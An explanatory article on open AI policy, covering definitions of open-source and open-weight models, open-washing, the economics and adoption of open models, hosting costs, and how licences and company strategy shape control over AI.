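# Open AI and open science policy: benefits, risks, auditing and commercial control

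## What does it mean for an AI system to be open?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is open to the degree that people outside the organisation that built it can obtain its parts and are allowed to run, study, change and share them. The debate is mostly about large language models and image generators. These programs acquire their abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program's output fits a huge collection of examples. Some developers keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access to the system. Others let anyone download the numbers, and a few publish everything, including the training examples. Supporters of openness argue that it spreads the benefits of AI, reduces a few companies' control over the technology and lets outsiders check developers' claims. Critics reply that anyone can misuse a model they can download,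 and that its developer can neither see nor stop them.

The two sides often have different kinds of release in mind, because the word "open" is used for all of them. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large, rich democracies, noted that the meaning of "open source AI" was still contested. They asked anyone who describes an AI as open to state at least which components they are making available.

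### The parts of a model

The central component of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To use them, a person also needs the running code: the architecture, which sets the order of the calculations, and the inference code, which puts an input through them. Anyone with the weights, the running code and enough hardware can run the model on their own machines without telling the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change what it knows or how it behaves. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds.

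Running an open-weight model can take a lot of hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights running on two linked desktop computers. Each computer has 512 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has, but together they have room for little more than one byte per weight.

A developer can also release the training data and the training code used to make a model. With only the data, people can train other models or search it for, for example, private addresses or questions from a test on which the model later scored well. The code alone shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training, and another team can try the same method on its own data. With both, people can retrain the model from scratch, leaving out part of the data or a training step to see what changes.

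*Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, gives an idea of how much computing power training takes. Olmicro is a set of five small language models that Ai2 released in November 2026 with their training data and code. The first and longest stage of training takes about a day on one eight-processor machine for the smallest model (275 million weights), and about a week on sixteen such machines for the largest (2.7 billion). Muse Spark Open has some 300 times as many weights as the largest Olmicro model. If the data and code for a model of that size were public, a handful of well-funded groups could repeat the training, and everyone else would mainly read them. Ai2 also published 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so that researchers can find the point at which a model picked up a particular skill.

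Documentation covers the technical report, the test results, and short standard summaries known as model cards and data cards. It describes what the developer did and what the model is for, but readers cannot check this description without the other parts of the system.

Openness also depends on the licence, which sets out what people may lawfully do with the components they download. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 65 per cent of the models and 72 per cent of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. Anyone who downloads one of these models has no stated permission to use it. When developers do license a model's weights, they usually choose a licence meant for software, although weights are data. White and colleagues consider this an untested legal grey area.

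### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a standards body, has maintained the accepted definition of open source software for nearly three decades. On 28 October 2024, after two years of work, it released a definition of open source AI (BigDATAwire, 2024). To qualify, a system must be available under terms that give everyone four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes.

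Those freedoms would be of little use if a developer could release the system in a form that nobody can work with. Open source software must therefore come as source code, the form in which a programmer would edit it. For a trained model, the drafters decided that the equivalent is the weights and other settings, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". A developer who publishes only weights and wants to call them open source must meet the same requirements.

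Developers do not always have to release the training data along with the description. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data by what the law allows. Developers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on. If data are merely public, like web pages that may vanish, or obtainable for a fee, developers must list them and say where to get them. If developers may not pass the data on at all, as with patients' records, a detailed description is enough. A hospital could use that description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

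This allowance for missing data became the most disputed point in the definition. The initiative defends it partly on legal grounds, because developers often have the right to train on a text but not to republish it. An article on the site All Things Open gives the example of the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, which allow training on copyrighted material but not its redistribution. The initiative argues that requiring developers to publish all their training data would limit open source AI to systems trained only on open data and exclude it from medicine. It also argues that training data are not source code, and the volunteers who examined existing systems for the initiative judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a model than access to the data.

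Critics responded on the Open Source Initiative's own forum, in a thread titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. One post there, from the team behind the main survey of "open" models, also objects to any yes-or-no definition, because corporate lobbies would then have only one test to influence. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* is more favourable, but points out that training data now come from every field of culture and education, so rules inherited from software can only be a starting point.

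The initiative seems to have the better case on modification, because people who adapt a finished model mostly start from its weights. It has the worse case on study, because a description of the data is the developer's own account, and an outsider cannot tell from a summary whether the data included a particular book or test question. The initiative itself acknowledges that open data give users the best way to study a system.

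The G7 ministers' typology, which the Open Source Initiative helped draft, is a compromise. It labels systems "Open Source AI with Open Data" if all their training data are available, and "Open Source AI" if some data are missing because sharing them is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that this exception is narrower than its own. For instance, a developer could no longer withhold a dataset that others can buy merely by listing the seller.

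Nobody certifies that AI systems meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* pointed out this gap while the definition was still in draft, and the initiative has since confirmed that it will review legal terms but not individual systems. In a trial that the initiative describes as a learning exercise, volunteers passed five models or model families, including Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI, and Ai2's OLMo. Three more, including the multilingual model BLOOM, would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

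### Classes and scales

White and colleagues pull apart two things that "open" runs together. Completeness is how many of a model's parts the developer releases. Openness, in their usage, is whether each part comes under a licence free of restrictions. Their framework lists 17 components and builds three classes from them:

- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card.
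- **Class II, Open Tooling:** all of that, plus the code for training, testing and running the model, the evaluation data, and supporting software.
- **Class I, Open Science:** all of that, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and intermediate checkpoints.

A release loses its class if any required component carries a restrictive licence, except for the raw training data, which may come under any licence or none. If the restricted component belongs to Class III, the model does not count as open under the framework. The Open Source AI Definition falls somewhere between Classes II and I, since it requires the data-preparation code but not every dataset.

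*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses a different scale, based on how outsiders can access a system. The most closed systems are available only within the organisation, as Google's image generator Imagen was when it was announced. The next level is staged release, which OpenAI chose in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes over nine months while it and its partners studied the possible harms. Hosted access follows, through a website or app where users type and read. Access through an API, which lets other programs call the model, gives researchers more freedom while still letting the developer track users and cut them off. Downloadable models come next, followed by fully open systems, whose components are all public.

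The two schemes classify BLOOM very differently. Solaiman places it at the fully open end, because its makers built it in public and released all the parts. White and colleagues say it is not open, because its licence forbids certain uses. Solaiman's single scale also treats staged release as a level, although staged release is a timetable on which a model may pass through several of the other levels. A later paper, *Beyond Release* (2025), adds that who can use a component depends on resources, usability and usefulness as well as availability.

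Solaiman also found that, among language models announced between 2018 and 2022, those with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open and the more powerful ones closed. Size is now a poor guide to whether a model is open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one in October 2026 if two American companies had not released new models that week.

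### Four models compared

Meta has recently released models on three different terms. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported in April 2026 that the company had launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, whereas it had released those of its earlier Llama models. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Muse Spark Open followed in October under a custom Meta licence.

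Ai2 released Olmo 3, the fully open model in the comparison, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data". Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists the published parts, and The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* gives the licence.

| | Olmo 3 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
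| Kind | Fully open | Open-weight, permissive licence | Open-weight, restricted licence | Closed |
| Published parts | Weights, checkpoints, training data and code, training logs, technical report | Weights | Weights, some running code, model card | No weights |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" | None to download; access through Meta's site and app, and a private API preview |
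| What an outsider can do | Run, fine-tune, redistribute, inspect the data, retrain | Run, fine-tune, redistribute | Run and fine-tune; commercial use is free for many developers, within limits | Send inputs, read outputs |
| Level on Solaiman's scale | Fully open | Downloadable | Downloadable | Hosted |
| Nearest G7 label | Open Source AI with Open Data | Open Weights AI | Weights Available AI | None |

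Olmo 3 and Muse Glimmer share a licence and differ in what comes with it. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open occupy the same level on Solaiman's scale, and the difference between them is a legal one, which the G7 labels catch. (The G7 keeps "open weights" for permissive licences. In the broader usage followed here, both are open-weight models.)

Few models are fully open. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes one, built by Swiss public institutions with 8 and 70 billion parameter versions, and with its data, code, weights and methods all documented. *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a report on a European workshop, lists Apertus and OLMo among the few fully open models, but notes that participants did not yet consider them to be at the frontier.

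### Open-washing

"Open-washing" means advertising a model as open, or as open source, while withholding much of what an open release would include. The main evidence is *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), which compared more than 45 supposedly open systems on 14 points, from training datasets to scientific and technical documentation. Many were open-weight at best, and their providers withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. The label can be worth money as well as goodwill, because the EU's AI Act regulates open source systems differently from others.

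The survey continues as the European Open Source AI Index, whose news pages, which include *Open-washing and the EU AI act* (Liesenfeld, 2024), have since added cases. In August 2025 the index called Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, the least open "open" assistant, and that December it faulted the Mistral 3 family for doing little to raise the standard of openness. The index traces open-washing to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, also notes that people call Llama and Mistral models open despite their restrictive licences.

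It is harder to establish how much of this is deliberate. Anyone can check whether a dataset is public or a licence restricts use, but "washing" implies a motive, and White and colleagues attribute some of the problem to confusion about which licences suit which parts. They also describe people who fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and then reissue it under a permissive one, which they have no right to do. Journalists add to the confusion. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) uses the careful term in its headline but calls the same models "open-source" in its first sentence. Constellation Research wrote that Muse Spark 1.2 would "go open source", but the release consisted of weights with commercial restrictions.

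One remedy is to rate different aspects of openness instead of giving a single verdict. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, scores availability separately from transparency in its Openness Index, so a developer who releases weights but explains nothing gets credit only for the weights.

### Open models, open algorithms, open science

An open algorithm, which is easy to confuse with an open model, is a decision or ranking procedure whose rules or code are public or open to inspection, such as the formula an agency uses to score benefit claims or the program that orders posts in a social media feed. It may contain no trained model, and if it does contain one, the operator can publish the surrounding code and keep the model's weights private. People also want open algorithms for different reasons than they want open models. For example, someone whose benefit claim was rejected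 wants to know why, and has little use for a copy of the software.

Open science means making research outputs, methods and tools available for anyone to check and reuse. Releasing a model's weights can fall well short of this, because nobody can repeat the training from the weights alone. Researchers can practise open science on a closed model by publishing their prompts, measurements and analysis, but others can rerun the experiment only while the developer keeps the model available.

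### Release runs one way

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026, and six months later PyTorch announced that version 1.2 had open weights (*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A developer may take down the download page or put stricter terms on the next version, but the copies on other people's machines still work.

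An accidental release of a model's weights is as irreversible as a deliberate one. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, which made the remaining stages pointless.

Open models are harder to repair for the same reason. The host of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas corrected open weights help only those who install them. But the permanence that worries safety teams is also part of what users want, because a business with its own copy of a model does not depend on a host to keep offering it unchanged and at an affordable price.

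The asymmetry gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, since a closed model can still be opened later. The strength of that reason depends on how much the delay would hurt the people who would have used the weights, and on how much danger releasing them would add.

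## Do open models spread the benefits of AI?

Supporters of open models say they benefit users in four ways. People who download a model pay for the computing needed to run it, but not for its training. They can adapt it to a language or trade that its developer ignored. They can run it on their own machines, which matters to a hospital whose records may not leave the building or a farmer with no phone signal. They can also keep using it indefinitely, because the developer cannot recall published weights.

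All four claims are about what users could do. How many people actually gain depends on whether they use open models, and on what they need besides the download. (Openness may also weaken large companies' market power and help researchers and cyber defenders, but those are separate arguments.)

### Price and performance

The claim that open models cost less to use has the most data behind it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can pay to use several hundred open and closed models. Sellers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Nagle and Yue collected daily usage and prices from May to September 2025, took each model's lowest price, and matched the models with their scores on public tests. Their sample covered at most about 1 per cent of the market.

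Open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens, weighted by use, while closed models cost $1.86. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, had five sellers, but they all charged the same price. The open models performed nearly as well as the closed ones, averaging about 90 per cent of their scores on graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, the best open model took about 13 weeks to match the best closed one, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

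Closed models accounted for about four-fifths of the tokens customers bought and about 96 per cent of the revenue. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. They present this as a correlation and do not claim that openness itself caused the lower use.

To put a figure on the lost savings, they worked out what customers would have paid if they had switched. For each week of the summer and each closed model, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, got 75 per cent on the science questions at 18 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 67 per cent at $2. Wherever such an alternative existed, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it on paper. The platform's total bill fell by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the test and on how they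 chose among several alternatives. They applied the median fall, 70.6 per cent, to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025 by extrapolating from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion a year

That is the saving customers passed up, if they care only about price and test scores. Open models actually saved their users far less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion compared with the cheapest closed models that scored at least as well.

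The larger figure probably overstates what customers lost. As Nagle and Yue point out, some could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Others may have had good reasons to stay, such as legal recourse against an established company or software already tuned to one model. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are, because many of the closed models' most impressive gains do not seem to show up in those tests, according to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. But the estimate also leaves out the gains from fine-tuning open models, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth more than the savings.

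### The shift in 2026

Customers on the same platform have since switched to open-weight models in large numbers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that these models' share of tokens rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Vercel, a cloud company that routes requests from business applications to AI models, recorded a similar change. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share rose from 11 per cent in April to 36 per cent in July, counting only four Chinese developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports 56 per cent for August.

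Most spending still goes to closed models. They accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter and 86 per cent of estimated spending at Vercel in August. Vercel's August shares imply that a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much as one from an open-weight model.

Tokens are also a poor guide to how many people benefit. Most of OpenRouter's tokens now come from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and resend their earlier instructions and results each time. In October 2026 the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average request from a person. Open models do much of this token-heavy work, while closed models still dominate everyday chat, according to Business Standard (2026), an Indian newspaper. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports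 that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model in a working product or service in June, when such models handled 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens.

The switch did make AI cheaper, but it was only part of the reason prices fell. The average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter dropped by 84 per cent between early January and late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, attributes 28 per cent of that drop to users moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33 per cent to services reusing input they had already processed.

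Users of open models also get new abilities about four months later than users of closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). For most purposes, a four-month-old model is good enough, but the gap is wider on some tasks. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent.

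### What download counts miss

Many open models run on private machines, where no platform sees them, so researchers often count downloads instead. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. By the end of that period Chinese developers' models had 1.15 billion downloads, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million. The total of 2.04 billion was six times that of a year earlier. (Lambert and Brand also give a figure of over 3 billion for all the models they track.)

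The regions in these figures are where developers have their headquarters. The figures don't show where users live, so 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models could reflect wide use in Africa or almost none.

Download counts are also an imprecise measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of the total, partly because they are cheap to run and popular in automated tests. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

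Lambert and Brand argue that the other usage data they examined show the same trends. That seems true of whole regions, but it isn't true of some individual models. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27 per cent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, with no matching rise in downloads.

Surveys come closer to counting people. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. It found that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Use of open models was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89 per cent. Researchers also use open models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of the 2026 papers relying on a single model family used an open-weight one.

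### Adapting models to local needs

A company that sells to the whole world has little reason to work on a language with few paying customers. Mozilla's report opens with three projects that met local needs. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. The third project is Apertus, the fully open Swiss model trained on public supercomputers.

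These cases only partly support the argument. The cassava tool is good evidence that a model can be useful on modest hardware and without the internet. But the Swiss group trained its own model, which is far beyond most communities' means. The New Zealand broadcaster chose a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and this local control is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone may reuse anything. A working model also doesn't prove that its users are better off. Useful evidence would include how many words the speech models get wrong compared with the best commercial service, how often experts agree with the cassava tool's diagnoses, and whether farmers who use it lose less of their crop.

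Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one, and many people do it. Lambert and Brand found that 69 per cent of the new adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen models. But they counted any adaptation with more than five downloads, so the figure includes many experiments that may never have helped anybody.

Adapting a model to a language also takes text or speech in that language, and shared data are spread very unevenly across languages. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English datasets make up 57.4 per cent of the volume on Hugging Face, although English speakers are 18.5 per cent of the world's population. Arabic datasets make up 0.2 per cent of the volume, while Arabic speakers are 4.1 per cent of the population. Multilingual datasets account for another 35 per cent,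 so Arabic's share is somewhat higher than this figure. For a small language, collecting the data may be most of the work of adapting a model, and open weights don't reduce that work.

### Private data and withdrawn models

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone. Closed services cannot fully match this, but they satisfy many customers with security audits, terms that fit American health-privacy law, and a promise to keep no customer data. Mozilla lists this ready-made compliance among closed services' remaining advantages. An organisation that hosts its own model has to arrange the equivalent itself. In a survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 26 per cent of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, almost as many as named the cost of computing. Running a model locally is therefore most valuable where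 the law forbids sending data out at all, or where the connection is too poor for an online service.

Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and returned on 1 July. Vercel reports that daily use went back almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had not used it before. It is unclear why so many of the earlier teams stayed away. A business with its own copy of an open model would have had no such interruption. A business that buys an open model from a host is less protected, because the host can drop the model, but the business can look for another host with the same weights.

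### Hardware and skills

Critics object that access to a model does not guarantee benefit from it. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They are writing about attackers, but schools and rural clinics face the same obstacle. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server is ten points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below.

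Skills seem to matter at least as much as money. In SlashData's survey, 51 per cent of developers who used open models had one in production, against 63 per cent for closed models. Poor performance was among the least common complaints. Developers had more trouble with deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, which the seller of a closed model takes care of. Bigger budgets don't seem to solve these problems, because company size made little difference with open models. Between 53 and 57 per cent of professional developers had one in production, whatever the size of their company. For closed models, the share was 54 per cent at small businesses and 73 per cent at large enterprises. The survey covered only developers, and organisations without any are presumably further behind.

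### When does hosting pay?

Most users don't need their own hardware, because they can pay a host to run an open model for them. A rough calculation shows how much an organisation must use a large model before running it in-house becomes cheaper than paying a host.

Suppose it can rent a big enough server for $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month, whether the server is busy or idle. Actual rents vary. OpenRouter's figures for late November give an estimate of the price of buying tokens. The average across all models was 14 cents per million tokens. Open-weight models had 78 per cent of the tokens and a little over a quarter of the spending, so their average price was about 5 cents. The most capable open-weight models cost much more. Vercel found that two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, sold at over eleven times DeepSeek's rate, so the table also uses a price of 50 cents. The break-even volume is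 the monthly rent divided by the price per token.

| | Service charges 5 cents per million tokens | Service charges 50 cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even volume per month | 292 billion tokens | 29.2 billion tokens |
| The same in agent requests (86,200 tokens each) | 3.4 million | 340,000 |
| The same in requests from people (3,500 tokens each) | 83 million | 8.3 million |
| Average load on the server | 111,000 tokens per second | 11,100 tokens per second |
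| Break-even volume with $10,000 a month of staff time | 492 billion tokens | 49.2 billion tokens |

The server also has to be fast enough to handle this volume. If it can process at most 20,000 tokens per second (another assumption), its tokens cost about 28 cents per million even when it runs at full capacity day and night. Hosting then always costs more than a service that charges 5 cents, and adding servers does not help, because each adds its own rent. Hosting becomes cheaper than the 50-cent service once the server is busy about 56 per cent of the time, or 94 per cent if the organisation also has to pay for the staff time.

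A commercial host can keep its hardware busy nearly all the time by pooling the demand of many customers, but a single clinic or school, which has little demand at night, cannot. Its cheapest way to use a large open model is to buy tokens from a host, but that requires an internet connection and sends its data to someone else. If it needs to work offline or keep its data in the building, it can either pay more to host the large model itself or settle for a smaller one on a machine it already owns.

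## Does openness reduce companies' control over AI?

The case that openness weakens companies' control starts with customers' choice of supplier. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can sell access to it, and other developers can build rivals on top of it. A clinic that buys access to an open model still depends on the company hosting it, but can choose which company that is. The original developer therefore has less power to raise the price, drop a customer or decide what people may do with the model.

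How much control a company loses overall by opening a model depends on what else it owns. It can give away one model and still own the data centres, an app with a billion daily users and the means of training the next model.

### Competing with published weights

By releasing the weights of its Llama models, Meta helped its competitors get started. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama. By early 2026, developers on Hugging Face were basing most of their new adaptations on Alibaba's Qwen instead.

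Openness also gives customers more bargaining power. They can keep using an open model when they change hosts, so the hosts have to compete on price. Customers who leave a closed model have to switch to a different one, rewrite their prompts and test everything again.

But Qwen's popularity can also look like a new concentration of control. If most adaptations start from one company's models, that company decides which model sizes and languages other developers have to work with, and whether to release another version.

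### What stays concentrated

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who research the politics of technology, have made the best-known case that openness mostly leaves companies' power intact. They published it as a working paper in 2023 and then in *Nature* in 2024, as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*. They start from the premise that AI needs costly resources that are "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023), so the promises of open source software do not carry over to it. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but they argue that this alone does not shift power, and they examine each resource to explain why.

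Computing power is the most important source of companies' control over AI. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and Nvidia designs most of them. Developers usually program these with Nvidia's CUDA software, which runs only on Nvidia's chips, so they have to rework their code to switch to another maker. Most developers rent the processors from a few cloud companies. Most users of the largest open models also have to pay someone for servers, because the models are too big for ordinary computers. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes.

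Anyone can collect public web pages as training data, but a large company also has records of how people use its products, and it can pay publishers for material that others are not allowed to copy. Widder, Whittaker and West also point to the workers, often badly paid contractors, who label examples and rate a model's answers to turn data into a usable model. People who download the weights get the result of that work, but they would have to pay for it again to make their own model.

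Development frameworks, the software libraries programmers use to build and train models, are already free. The paper discusses two of them, PyTorch, created by Meta, and TensorFlow, created by Google. It argues that free frameworks still strengthen these companies, because outside work fits easily into their systems and new graduates already know how to use their tools. This is the weakest part of the argument. Meta benefits from PyTorch but can't use it to shut anyone out, since anyone may copy and change the code, and Meta handed the project to a foundation in 2022.

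Distribution matters more. A company with a search engine, an office suite or a social network can immediately offer its model to its existing users. An open model on Hugging Face may be just as good but reach only people who look for it. This may be part of why closed models still dominate everyday chat.

The strong models that Chinese developers have trained and published since 2024 count against the paper, because American export controls restrict those developers' access to the best chips. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A lead in computing therefore gives a shorter lead in models than the paper would suggest. The paper still seems right that those who can train such models are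 mostly companies with a great deal of money, in two countries.

So each side is right about a different kind of control. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence gives up control over that model's price and uses, but still decides whether to make a successor and on what terms to release it.

### Why companies give models away

Developers shared models freely before anyone thought of selling them. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) traces the practice back to 2012 and AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Giving models away needs explaining only once they are expensive to make and could earn money.

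The usual explanation for why a company gives its model away is that it sells something else. Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. Suppose a cloud company could earn $100 million a year by selling access to its model, or an extra $150 million a year from renting out servers if the model were free. It would earn more by giving the model away. Nvidia is in this position because it sells processors, and Alibaba is partly in it because it runs a large cloud business.

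Setting a standard works more slowly. If outside programmers build on a company's model, their improvements and tools suit its systems, and the company gets them for free. Openness also helps with hiring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in a 2017 paper on openness that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because published work builds their reputation. He added that this probably matters most to the best young researchers.

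A company that is behind its competitors has further reasons to release its models openly, and less to lose. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that open release wins Chinese start-ups the attention they need to find investors and staff. It also gets around their shortage of chips, since a company that can't serve many users while training its next model can let others run the current one for users. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Chinese chipmakers also benefit because they get a model to tune their hardware to.

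These reasons weaken when the model becomes the developer's main product, or when other companies start making money the developer wanted to make from it.

Meta's history follows this pattern fairly closely. Its licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed free commercial use but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which restricted only its largest rivals. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. A year later he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed service. Both safety and commercial reasons favoured keeping it closed, and nobody outside the company can tell how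 much each counted.

After a period of keeping its models closed, Meta had by October published its small Muse models on permissive terms and the large one on restrictive terms. Alibaba arrived at much the same arrangement. It kept its Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 flagships closed while publishing smaller models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It then decided to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first downloadable model in its Max series, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has a permissive licence, but the flagship does not. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* presents the small model as a way to find customers, because programmers build on it for free and those whose businesses outgrow it end up paying Alibaba for the large one.

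### Licences that keep competitors out

Several Chinese developers now publish weights on terms that limit how other companies can sell the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, for example, sets a revenue threshold for companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, which it defines as "giving a third party access to language model inference or fine-tuning". If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any twelve months, the company "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use.

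The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. The newsletter Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The threshold doesn't affect most other users. A bank of any size can run Kimi K3 for its own staff without asking permission. A company that builds the model into a translation app doesn't have to negotiate either, but it has to display the name "Kimi K3" once the app has 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

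| Model | Year | Who must get permission for commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Nobody; very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | Sellers of model access or coding assistants with over $50 million in revenue |
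| MiniMax M2.7 | 2026 | Everyone |

Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) traces how Moonshot's terms tightened from K2 to K3. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes the Qwen licence as a departure from Alibaba's earlier permissive one. MiniMax (2026), another Chinese developer, has the strictest terms in the table. Its licence states that "commercial use requires prior written authorization".

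These terms matter because competition between hosts made open models cheap. When Kimi K3 came out, Willison found seven companies selling it on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The licence may not be the whole explanation, since these were early prices and a model with 2.8 trillion weights is expensive to run. But if a host needs the developer's agreement, the developer can set terms that keep the host from undercutting its prices.

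### Countries that depend on foreign models

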